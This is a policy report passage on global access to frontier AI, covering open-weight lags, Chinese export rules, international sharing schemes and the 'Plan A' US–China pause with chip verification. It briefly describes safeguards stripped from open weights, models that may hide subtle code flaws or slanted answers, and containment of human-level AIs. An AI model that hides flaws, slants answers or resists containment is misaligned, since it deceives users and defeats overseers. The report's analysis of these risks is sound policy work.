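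The estimate of talent needs similar care. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 work in or originally came from a country other than the United States and China. That count includes, for example, a French researcher who has spent 15 years at a Californian company, and it doesn't measure how many such people would move. Citations also favour established academics over the engineers who keep a huge training run from failing. The blueprint proposes to draw people back with high salaries and a more responsible project, and some would probably come.

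China's experience is the best evidence that Forethought may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a fifth of the American computing power in those 2025 figures. But they had three times as much hardware as the blueprint's G7 group, and American lawmakers say they made much of their progress by copying American models through distillation. A group of US allies could hardly do that openly. A joint project would also need to make decisions quickly, which multinational projects with many funders often fail to do.

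The blueprint argues that the project would be worthwhile even if it fell short, because it would train engineers, build data centres and give its members more weight in negotiations. However, a model that is a year behind has to compete with better ones that anyone can download for free. The strongest reason to build it is that members would still have a model if developers stopped releasing free ones. For countries outside the partnership, the project would be one more provider of metered access, though a provider owned by many governments might find it harder to agree to cut anyone off.

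### How far behind the downloadable models are

In early December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On December 3 Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

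The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Fable 5 had been the first to reach that level, in June, just before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. Less than six months later, on December 1, Amazon let anyone in the world download Ergo. The government was reportedly concerned about hacking, which a general score doesn't measure well, but for most other purposes the ban would have delayed foreign access to this level of capability only briefly.

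Other measures give longer lags.

| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | Best available, on average | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Best available | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Best available | 8–10 months |

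The third row comes from Epoch AI, whose earlier estimate on the same index was three months. The last two come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks. Developers may train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles new work. A ministry should perhaps plan for a lag of six months or more, whatever the headline figure.

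A single ranking can be even more flattering. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. All of these comparisons also leave out models that the labs have built but not released.

The value of guaranteed access to American models depends on how far free models lag behind them. If the lag is three months, a country that loses access falls back three months. Most schools and tax offices would barely notice, but a network defender might notice at once. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a three-month lag could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

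### What a country gets with the weights

A country that runs downloaded weights on its own chips is safe from a sudden cut-off, and no provider can secretly weaken the model's answers, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5. The country can also retrain the model on local languages or laws. A country without data centres benefits too, because many companies can host the same open model, and if one drops a customer, another can take over with little change.

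But the country needs a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They take up 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the compressed model takes at least 18 of them, which in practice means three eight-chip servers.

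At the speed assumed earlier for chip quotas, 1,000 tokens a second per chip, those 24 chips could serve about 52,000 people making 20 short requests a day. A country of 50 million people making requests at the same rate would need about 23,000 chips, and perhaps twice as many to handle busy hours. It would have to get them from the same suppliers, under the same export controls, as chips for any other purpose.

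Renting is easier. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at launch, a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2. Serving the light user from the earlier cost example would cost about $58 a year. Renting is still metered access, but the customer can move to another host or buy its own servers.

Downloaded weights also don't improve by themselves. A government can retrain them on new information, but it can't bring them up to the level of next year's models without much of a frontier lab's skill and hardware. The licence may be another problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows that the company published Kimi under its own terms, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited most military uses. A developer would struggle to enforce such terms against a foreign government, but a bank or a defence contractor would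 have to take them seriously.

### Hackers can download the weights too

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't close an attacker's account, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the computing cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An American frontier lab had reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools without help, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale five months earlier.

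Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so outsiders can see the repair for a security flaw before users receive the update. *Open-weight models* reports that in Epoch AI's test, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have had to click only once.

Criminals already appear to use such tools. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have protected themselves by refusing to use Chinese AI, because the attacker chose the model. Any country can be harmed this way, even if it never downloads a model itself.

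Developers can reduce the danger before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately lowered it. This may also hurt defenders, since a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may be worse at showing which ones need urgent repair. Someone with enough computing power could also try to train the skill back in.

### The US House report on Chinese models

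American lawmakers see a wider threat in the spread of Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies had chosen the models for work such as customer service and coding. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap and good enough to spread widely before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

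They argue that Beijing wants lasting dependence. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sell at a loss, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The warning is reasonable for future models, but the comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A phone network needs its manufacturer for parts and repairs, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if Moonshot disappears. A foreign government might also point out that an American service creates a more immediate dependence, since the provider can cut off access within a day.

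The committee also warns, more convincingly, that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A model on an isolated network can't send data to China, but it could still write code with a subtle flaw or slant its answers on political subjects. A country could reduce the risk by having a different model check important work and by limiting what the AI can do without approval. These precautions require skilled people, who are scarcest in the countries most likely to choose a free model.

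The chairmen also complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers wanted. Eleven days later, Amazon published Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi but gives cautious governments a reasonable American alternative.

### Signs that China may stop giving its best models away

Open models help a country only as long as someone keeps publishing them, and Chinese companies that can sell a frontier-level service have a commercial reason to stop. The three companies Beijing consulted over the summer, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, already kept some models closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

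The summer meetings were about national security. The commerce ministry led them, and participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, according to two of the three unnamed people who described the talks. The limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system that would bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models or let them offer those models only within China.

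The rules that followed were milder. On October 16, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers of these technologies abroad the same day, and the public could comment on the draft until November 15. *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explained that the thresholds include more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability among the world's top ten. The government would ban exports of models trained on data that it classes as core to national security.

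AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that under Beijing's draft export rules, foreigners could still use even restricted models through an API, a website or an app. Like the American diffusion rule of 2025, the draft controls transfers of the technology but not metered access to it.

For now, China's export controls are lenient towards open releases. In an interview published by ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised near-automatic licences for them and said that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days and went ahead with their releases, according to a report by the CCTV-linked account, relayed in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after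 the announcement, although the model is well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

The open route has therefore survived its first test, but Beijing now keeps a register of what its companies send abroad and could begin to refuse them licences. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, are to get extra help with some transfers, so access to Chinese technology may come to depend on diplomacy too. If China restricted access, American companies could fill part of the gap by continuing to publish models like Ergo, unless Washington objected or the two governments agreed on something like Plan A, which would ban open frontier weights.

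Neither government could recall models that people have already downloaded. Kimi's full weights fit on one large hard drive, so even a country that can't yet afford the chips to run them could keep a copy.

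## An international body to allot access

Most countries make nothing that American AI companies need, and many lack the servers and engineers to run a large downloaded model. On their own, they can only take the terms a provider offers. An international body could buy access in bulk for many of them, or hold models and computing power itself, and divide these among its members. It would need money, a rule for who gets how much, and a way to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

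### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies. Member states and development programmes would fund it. The Collaborative would rent models from frontier labs, or pay for the development of suitable ones, and offer them to members at affordable prices. It would also help with training and infrastructure. Several of the paper's 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the idea came partly from people inside the companies that would sell to the Collaborative.

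The body would be modeled partly on Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts and sometimes promises to buy a vaccine before it exists, which gives companies a reason to develop products for customers with little money. An AI version could promise to pay for a model that works well in Hausa or Khmer.

Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that access could be a reward for states that agree to regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. The body could use its own models to repair flaws in critical software and check whether others were following the rules. If a neutral coalition had strong AI, falling behind in a race between great powers might matter less.

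A body that exists to help poor people should admit nearly every country, but one that holds frontier models has to be selective. Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that join a safety regime. They would also restrict the movement of model weights. Even so, they doubt the body could spread powerful AI widely without spreading its dangers, because a model good enough to protect a power grid could also help someone attack one.

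They are also unsure whether the Collaborative would be a good use of aid money, since poor infrastructure and education hold people back more than lack of access does. Clinicians at the Nairobi clinics ignored much of a cheap tool's advice, which gives this doubt some support.

A Collaborative that rented its models could also lose access to them. It would have lost Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, along with everyone else, and even a ban that spared Americans would have shut out its non-American members. Contracts with providers in several countries would reduce this risk. Holding the model weights would reduce it further, but a frontier lab would have to hand over its most valuable asset.

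### The GovAI and Oxford reports

In a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis and colleagues compare many ways of sharing AI but do not settle on a single institution. They find three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control), and the foreign-policy interests of the leading states.

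The reason for sharing AI affects what an international body should provide. Cheap access to a foreign model may be enough for economic growth, but it could set back self-determination, because a country that builds its public services around rented AI may be more vulnerable if access is withdrawn than if it had never had the AI. A leading state that wants influence may welcome that dependence.

Companies could subsidize access by charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Many software companies already vary their prices by country. But customers in rich countries could get the lower price with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, and AI companies that are losing money can afford few discounts.

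Governments could pay instead, through subsidies, export loans or a shared fund, but their record isn't encouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income, so a body that relies on donations would probably be short of money.

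The GovAI report leaves open who should qualify, whether every state should get the same amount of access, whether shares should be based on population, and whether the poorest should get more or get it sooner. It suggests limiting misuse by keeping model weights with the provider and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared chips to train dangerous models. It recommends starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and narrow tools for health or farming. That is sensible, but it would do little for a country that needs a frontier model to defend its networks.

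In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Oxford researchers Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) tried to put access and safety into one scheme, which combines redistribution of AI income, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what recipient countries need in place before they can benefit.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) makes more concrete suggestions. It draws on an expert workshop and was written for India's February 2026 AI summit. ("Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West.) It proposes a public store of datasets, efficient models and APIs that any partner country could adapt, under licences with safeguards against misuse. India's national supercomputers could host the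 first hub, which would give out computing credits and train officials from partner countries. India would presumably bear much of the early cost.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative draws on medicine for ways to widen access to companies' closed models. Patent pools, in which several owners let others use their inventions on common terms, and cheaper licences for poorer countries helped to spread life-saving drugs. Similar arrangements would probably achieve less for AI. A drug patent describes how to make the drug, so a competent factory can start production, but AI companies protect their models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret. A licence to use an AI technique is also of little use to a country that can't afford to train a model with it.

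### Access in return for safety commitments

A leading state could also run such a scheme itself and choose the members. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the US government might offer allies monitored access to frontier models that it keeps off the open market. In return, the allies would act at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. The essay draws on "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition of states that regulates AI, agrees not to spread dangerous capabilities, and shares benefits to offset the burden of regulation.

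The United States and its companies would supply the service, and any state that made the commitments could qualify. To reduce misuse, the provider could offer a model one to three generations old or one built for a single field. It could also filter answers, monitor use in real time, limit how many copies run at once, or slow the model down. Most of these limits would make the access less valuable, so a recipient would want to know which ones applied before signing.

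*Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests using such deals to protect the American lead, so that a US-led project could slow down for safety work. Rivals would want much more than access to an American service. China, for instance, would be unlikely to stop its own development in exchange for access that Washington could end at will. The essay therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, such as giving another state a say in how the most advanced models are used.

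Sharing might make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between countries and leads a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Metered access carries less of this risk than handing over weights or training methods, though distillation could still help a lagging country catch up.

The larger difficulty is that the provider can end monitored access, which makes it safe to offer but a poor reward. A state that closed a weapons programme in exchange couldn't quickly restart it, but could lose its AI access the same day. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that each side take small, reversible steps, backed by treaties and penalties agreed in advance. The parties could also put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, who would hand them over if either side broke the deal. These measures might work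 for some years. According to the essay, they could fail once the United States was strong enough to break its promises without serious consequences, a problem for which it offers no solution.

### When an offer becomes pressure

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) objects that schemes of this kind reinforce American and Chinese power. It compares such schemes to foreign aid that great powers use to win influence, and says that poorer countries already feel pressure to choose allies and suppliers from one side. It also cites global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research and have usually missed out on the resulting products.

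Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading state could use AI to coerce other countries. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could share AI generously, wait until another country's public services relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it.

A condition on access is coercive if refusing it leaves a country worse off than if nobody had made the offer. An offer of extra access that a country can refuse while keeping everything it already had only adds a choice. By this test, allies have reason to worry, because in 2026 the US government took away access they already had while governments were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme.

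Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to find their own bargaining power. They suggest that India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand both frontier access and the means to develop models locally. Few other countries have a market that large, but regional groups might if they acted together. In February 2026, Bioni, Pigatto and other policy researchers appealed to rich countries instead. Their paper, *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, called on the G7 to set up "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing, data, models and platforms. As a G7 member, the United States would have to let someone enforce these guarantees against it.

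An international body could reduce the pressure even if it depended on American models. Its contracts could list the only grounds for suspending access, require several months' notice except in an emergency, and let an independent panel settle disputes. The US government could still break such a contract, but it would be breaking a promise to every member, which would hurt it more than quietly cutting off one small country.

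### Dividing 1,000 units among three countries

Suppose a body has 1,000 units of AI access to share each year. A unit could be a fixed number of tokens on a named model or of chip-hours. Country A has 200 million people and a GDP of $1 trillion, B has 50 million people and $2 trillion, and C has 10 million people and $1 trillion. Average income is $5,000 in A, $40,000 in B and $100,000 in C. The last rule in the table divides each country's population by its average income and shares out the units in proportion to the result.

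| Rule | A | B | C | Units per million people (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 769 | 192 | 38 | 3.8, 3.8, 3.8 |
| GDP | 250 | 500 | 250 | 1.3, 10, 25 |
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1.7, 6.7, 33 |
| Population divided by income | 967 | 30 | 2 | 4.8, 0.6, 0.2 |

A population rule gives each person the same share wherever they live, but A gets most of the units even if its people lack the electricity and phones to use them. A GDP rule favors countries that are already productive. It may produce more output at first, because B and C have more companies ready to use AI. B and C might also insist on it if members paid in proportion to GDP. But it gives each person in C 20 times as much as each person in A.

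Equal shares give every country the same amount regardless of its size, so small countries would like them. The American diffusion rule of 2025 set its ordinary chip caps this way. The last allocation rule helps the poor most but gives B and C little reason to join, let alone pay.

Resale would change who ends up using the AI. If each country were willing to spend 0.25% of its GDP on units, they would spend $10 billion in total, and a unit would cost $10 million. Under the population rule, A would keep 250 of its 769 units and sell 519 for about $5.2 billion. B would buy 308 of them and C the rest. A, B and C would end up with 250, 500 and 250 units, the same as under the GDP rule. Free resale would therefore divide the AI by purchasing power under either rule, and the choice of rule would affect only who gets the money.

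This may not be bad for A, which might prefer $5.2 billion for schools and power lines to AI it can't yet use. But its government might keep the money. Resale also makes equal shares look odd, because A and C would each sell 83 units to B for about $830 million. That is $4 for each person in A and $83 for each person in C, the richest of the three.

Resale also weakens the safeguards, since a unit meant for a health ministry could reach a criminal through two or three middlemen. The body could ban resale and check users' identities, but one holder might then waste units that another badly wanted. As a compromise, the body could buy back unused units at a fixed price and sell them only to users it had checked.

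### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

Nuclear power offers a precedent for a supply guarantee. Many countries with reactors buy their fuel abroad and could lose that supply in a political dispute. A country that fears this may build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. To weaken that motive, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan since 2019. Ho and colleagues name the reserve as a possible inspiration for their Collaborative.

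The reserve holds about 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for roughly three years. Governments and a private charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave about $150 million to create it. A country can buy from it if a disruption has cut off its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. The country must also accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material and be in good standing with the inspectors. The conditions are fixed in advance, so a buyer doesn't have to please the government that cut it off.

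A similar AI reserve would have to hold model weights and chips, because a prepaid account with an American company would fail in the emergency it was meant for. On the assumptions used earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, light use by 50 million people would take about 23,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power, before allowing for busy hours. The body could rent out the machines in normal times and reclaim them when a member lost its AI service.

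A reserve of AI would differ from a reserve of uranium in several ways. Uranium stored for ten years is still good fuel, but a stored AI model falls behind newer ones within months, and its chips do within a few years. Unless the labs agreed to supply better models, the reserve would hold mostly open-weight ones, so it would protect a country's basic services but not keep the country at the frontier. Reactors typically refuel every year or two, which gives a country time to apply, whereas a hospital might need its AI back the same day. Anyone making a bomb from reactor fuel would first have to enrich it much further, while a criminal can misuse a capable model immediately.

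### COVAX

COVAX tested whether an international body could share out something that governments all wanted at once. Gavi, the World Health Organization and the vaccine research coalition CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together, with donors paying for the poorer ones. In its first phase, COVAX planned to allot doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for a fifth of its people.

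COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under half of that. It had delivered close to two billion by about the end of 2023, when it closed. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to compete. In the spring of 2021, India halted most vaccine exports to deal with its own epidemic, which cut COVAX off from its most important early supplier, the Serum Institute of India.

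COVAX had a contract, a budget and a population rule, but the government of the country where the factory stood could override all three. A body that bought AI from American companies would have the same weakness. It could guard against this by signing contracts early, using suppliers in several countries, and getting each supplier's government to sign as well as the company.

AI differs from vaccines in other respects. Millions of people can use the same model if there are enough chips to run it, while a vaccine dose serves only one patient. People died while they waited for vaccines, whereas a country that waits a year for a given level of AI ability will probably get it much more cheaply, though its competitors will have advanced in the meantime. A vaccinated person also stays protected for a while whatever happens to the supplier, but AI access needs new money every year, and a donor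 that loses interest can end it.

### What the United Nations has set up

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The General Assembly then asked for ways to finance such work through voluntary contributions. The Secretary-General responded with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable internet and almost no AI expertise to those that develop leading models. For the lowest two tiers, it suggests a small amount of local computing power topped up with cloud services, paid for by taxes, philanthropy or aid because private investors would expect too little return.

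The tiers could be used to decide who qualifies for what. But the United Nations report focuses mainly on helping countries build their own computing, data and skills, and much less on guaranteeing them a frontier service. It also shows that much preparation remains. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first financing milestone as complete because the Secretary-General submitted the report. The milestone did not require anyone to contribute money.

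By late 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), a brief from NYU CIC, a New York University centre, had urged governments to use the first two Dialogues to produce an "AI Capacity and Access Framework". At the Dialogue's opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called for wider access for the billions of people without AI, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). He repeated the appeal in Shanghai on July 17 and asked companies as well as governments to help, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

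Neither the panel nor the Dialogue buys or allots AI. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Guterres said he would soon present proposals to help countries build AI capacity, according to the Namibian news site nbcnews.na. This suggests the fund was still an idea almost two years after the advisory body recommended it.

The UN could pay for little access itself. Its proposed programme budget for 2027 is $3.3 billion, a cut of $40.8 million, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). Serving the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty would cost about $2 billion a year with the small GPT-6 Luna model and about $164 billion with the frontier model Claude Fable 5.2, assuming the same light use as earlier, 20 short requests per person a day. Donors could afford the small model, although many of these people would first need electricity and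 a phone. The frontier model would cost about 50 times the UN's programme budget, so a body that wanted to offer it widely would need very large discounts from the companies, or would have to ration it to uses such as hospitals and network defence.

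## Plan A: a US–China agreement to raise AI capability in steps

Any international body that shares out frontier AI will depend on the United States and China for as long as their companies build the models. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest account so far of an intermediate path. It begins with an agreement between the two governments and describes year by year how they could delay superintelligence until 2040.

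Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of and thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. Introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, Rodriguez and Cox say the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

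Plan A assumes that the US government makes wise decisions throughout, while China and everyone else behave as they would in real life, which includes cheating when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan and introduced it on Astral Codex Ten, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat". The scenario can therefore test whether the plan would survive a rival that wants to cheat, but not whether an American president would choose it.

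### From the 2029 deal to 2040

In the scenario, a series of alarming new models convinces the US government in the late 2020s that AI is moving too fast. The government can't slow American companies without letting China overtake them, so in 2029 the president proposes joint rules, and China accepts. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors check them. The whole world then stops training new models. Existing models keep running, so hospitals and banks, for example, keep the AI they already use.

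Before companies build anything stronger, both governments want to be confident that nobody can steal model weights. In the scenario, they become confident quickly, and training resumes in January 2030. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* explains that this date isn't essential, because the pause could last longer. But the plan requires the two governments to agree eventually on whether the weights could be stolen.

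Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek then go back to building and selling models. They work in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They must also publish the algorithms they use to build AI and let outsiders examine their models, though the weights stay secret. The AI Futures Project calls this "total research transparency".

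| Years in the scenario | Training of new models | The world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stops everywhere after the deal | About 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year |
| 2030 to the mid-2030s | Resumes under a shared, rising ceiling | Grows about fivefold a year until 2033 |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Holds near the level of top human experts | Grows 1.3- to 2-fold a year |
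| 2040 | Superintelligence | Roughly 10,000 times the 2030 level |

During the hold, huge numbers of AIs work on making AI safe, and also on medicine, energy and other fields. The economy roughly doubles every year. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs share human aims, governments give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says the scenario moves that fast only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be certain of safety, people should give them that time.

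### Why the hold comes at the level of top experts

An AI as good as the best human experts at nearly everything is also as good as the best AI researchers, and a company can run a great many copies of it. In the AI Futures Project's default estimate, such AIs would reach superintelligence in about two months without restraint. A government would struggle to arrange a summit in that time, let alone test several generations of new models. Plan A therefore holds capability at the last point where people would still have time to stop.

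The level also has to be high enough for the AIs to do most of the safety research, as planned. Alexander adds that AIs at this level may be similar enough to today's that current safety techniques, though imperfect, would mostly work on them. During the hold, safety would depend mainly on containing the AIs inside the data centres and monitoring them.

A sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for years and still have a choice about handing over power. One reply accepted that if containment failed at top-expert level, AI capability would have to be held lower. The ceiling can therefore be adjusted, but only if both governments notice the problem and agree on a new level.

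The two-month estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody has seen an AI at this level. If it took long experiments to tell whether new AI designs worked, the last stretch would take longer and a somewhat higher ceiling might be safe. But planning the hold too late would be much worse than planning it too early, because the hold might then never happen, whereas an early hold would delay better AI by some years.

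The authors think the hold can't last indefinitely either. Alexander's main worry about going slowly is that the agreement would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only the computers of a university department. Inspectors could hardly find every group of computers that small.

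### Who decides what is too dangerous

Research transparency would expose cheating, and according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, it would also be the main way the two countries decide on rules. Each country would see what the other's researchers are doing, object to whatever looks dangerous, and try to negotiate a ban.

In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds early signs of a way to let AIs keep learning while they work. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety checks, which are done before a model's release and rely on the model changing little afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The dispute reaches the US president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts it too.

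A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, takes this episode as evidence that Plan A is only half of an agreement. The plan describes in detail how each side could inspect and destroy the other's computers, but gives no procedure for settling a disagreement before it gets that far. The World Trade Organization, by comparison, has a dispute process that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. In a reply on the same page, the AI Futures Project says that its members debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. That is probably true, but a government will want to know the procedure before it puts its economy at a rival's mercy.

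Even a good procedure might be too slow. A reader of the announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that its model is subtly smarter than the standard tests show and write to the American regulator, whose 200 employees are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time the two governments talk, several other companies have copied the technique. The reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would trust governments more to control physical things such as chips and factories.

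### Finding the chips and checking their use

Chips are easier to control because few companies design or make the advanced ones, and all of these companies are in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of the two. The two governments would tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would place inspectors in the factories. Most of the chips already in use sit in enormous data centres that need whole power stations. Sales records would help inspectors trace the others.

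The first inspections could be simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. The more advanced alternative is a mechanism on each chip that reports the chip's location.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. During the 2029 pause, for example, inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre that runs an old model from one that trains a new one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes would need special-purpose hardware in every data centre. Alexander expects suitable equipment to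 take only one or two years to develop. If governments began work on it only after signing a deal, the pause would start with cruder checks, and each side would have to accept more doubt about whether the other was complying.

None of this equipment helps with undeclared data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing one such verification system, leaves them outside its scope. In the discussion below the draft, its author agrees that tracking chips is a very important problem to solve first, and thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

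### How much computing power could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the American search is equally competent.

Alexander says inspectors would find 98.5% of chips. This is consistent with the estimate, since the 1.5% left hidden is close to the top of the range. A discussion of the AI Futures Project follow-up gives the middle estimate as 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents. That is 0.75% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes at the start of 2029, so inspectors would typically find slightly more than 99%. A reader of the original announcement quotes a still higher figure from the plan, 99.9%, but it seems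 to describe how much computing power inspectors could verify once they knew where it was. If so, it doesn't cover chips they had never found.

A small share of the world's chips can be a large share of one country's. Before the deal, China has about 8% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario. If all the hidden chips came out of that 8%, then 1.4% of the world total would be more than a sixth of China's own:

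1.4 ÷ 8 = 17.5%

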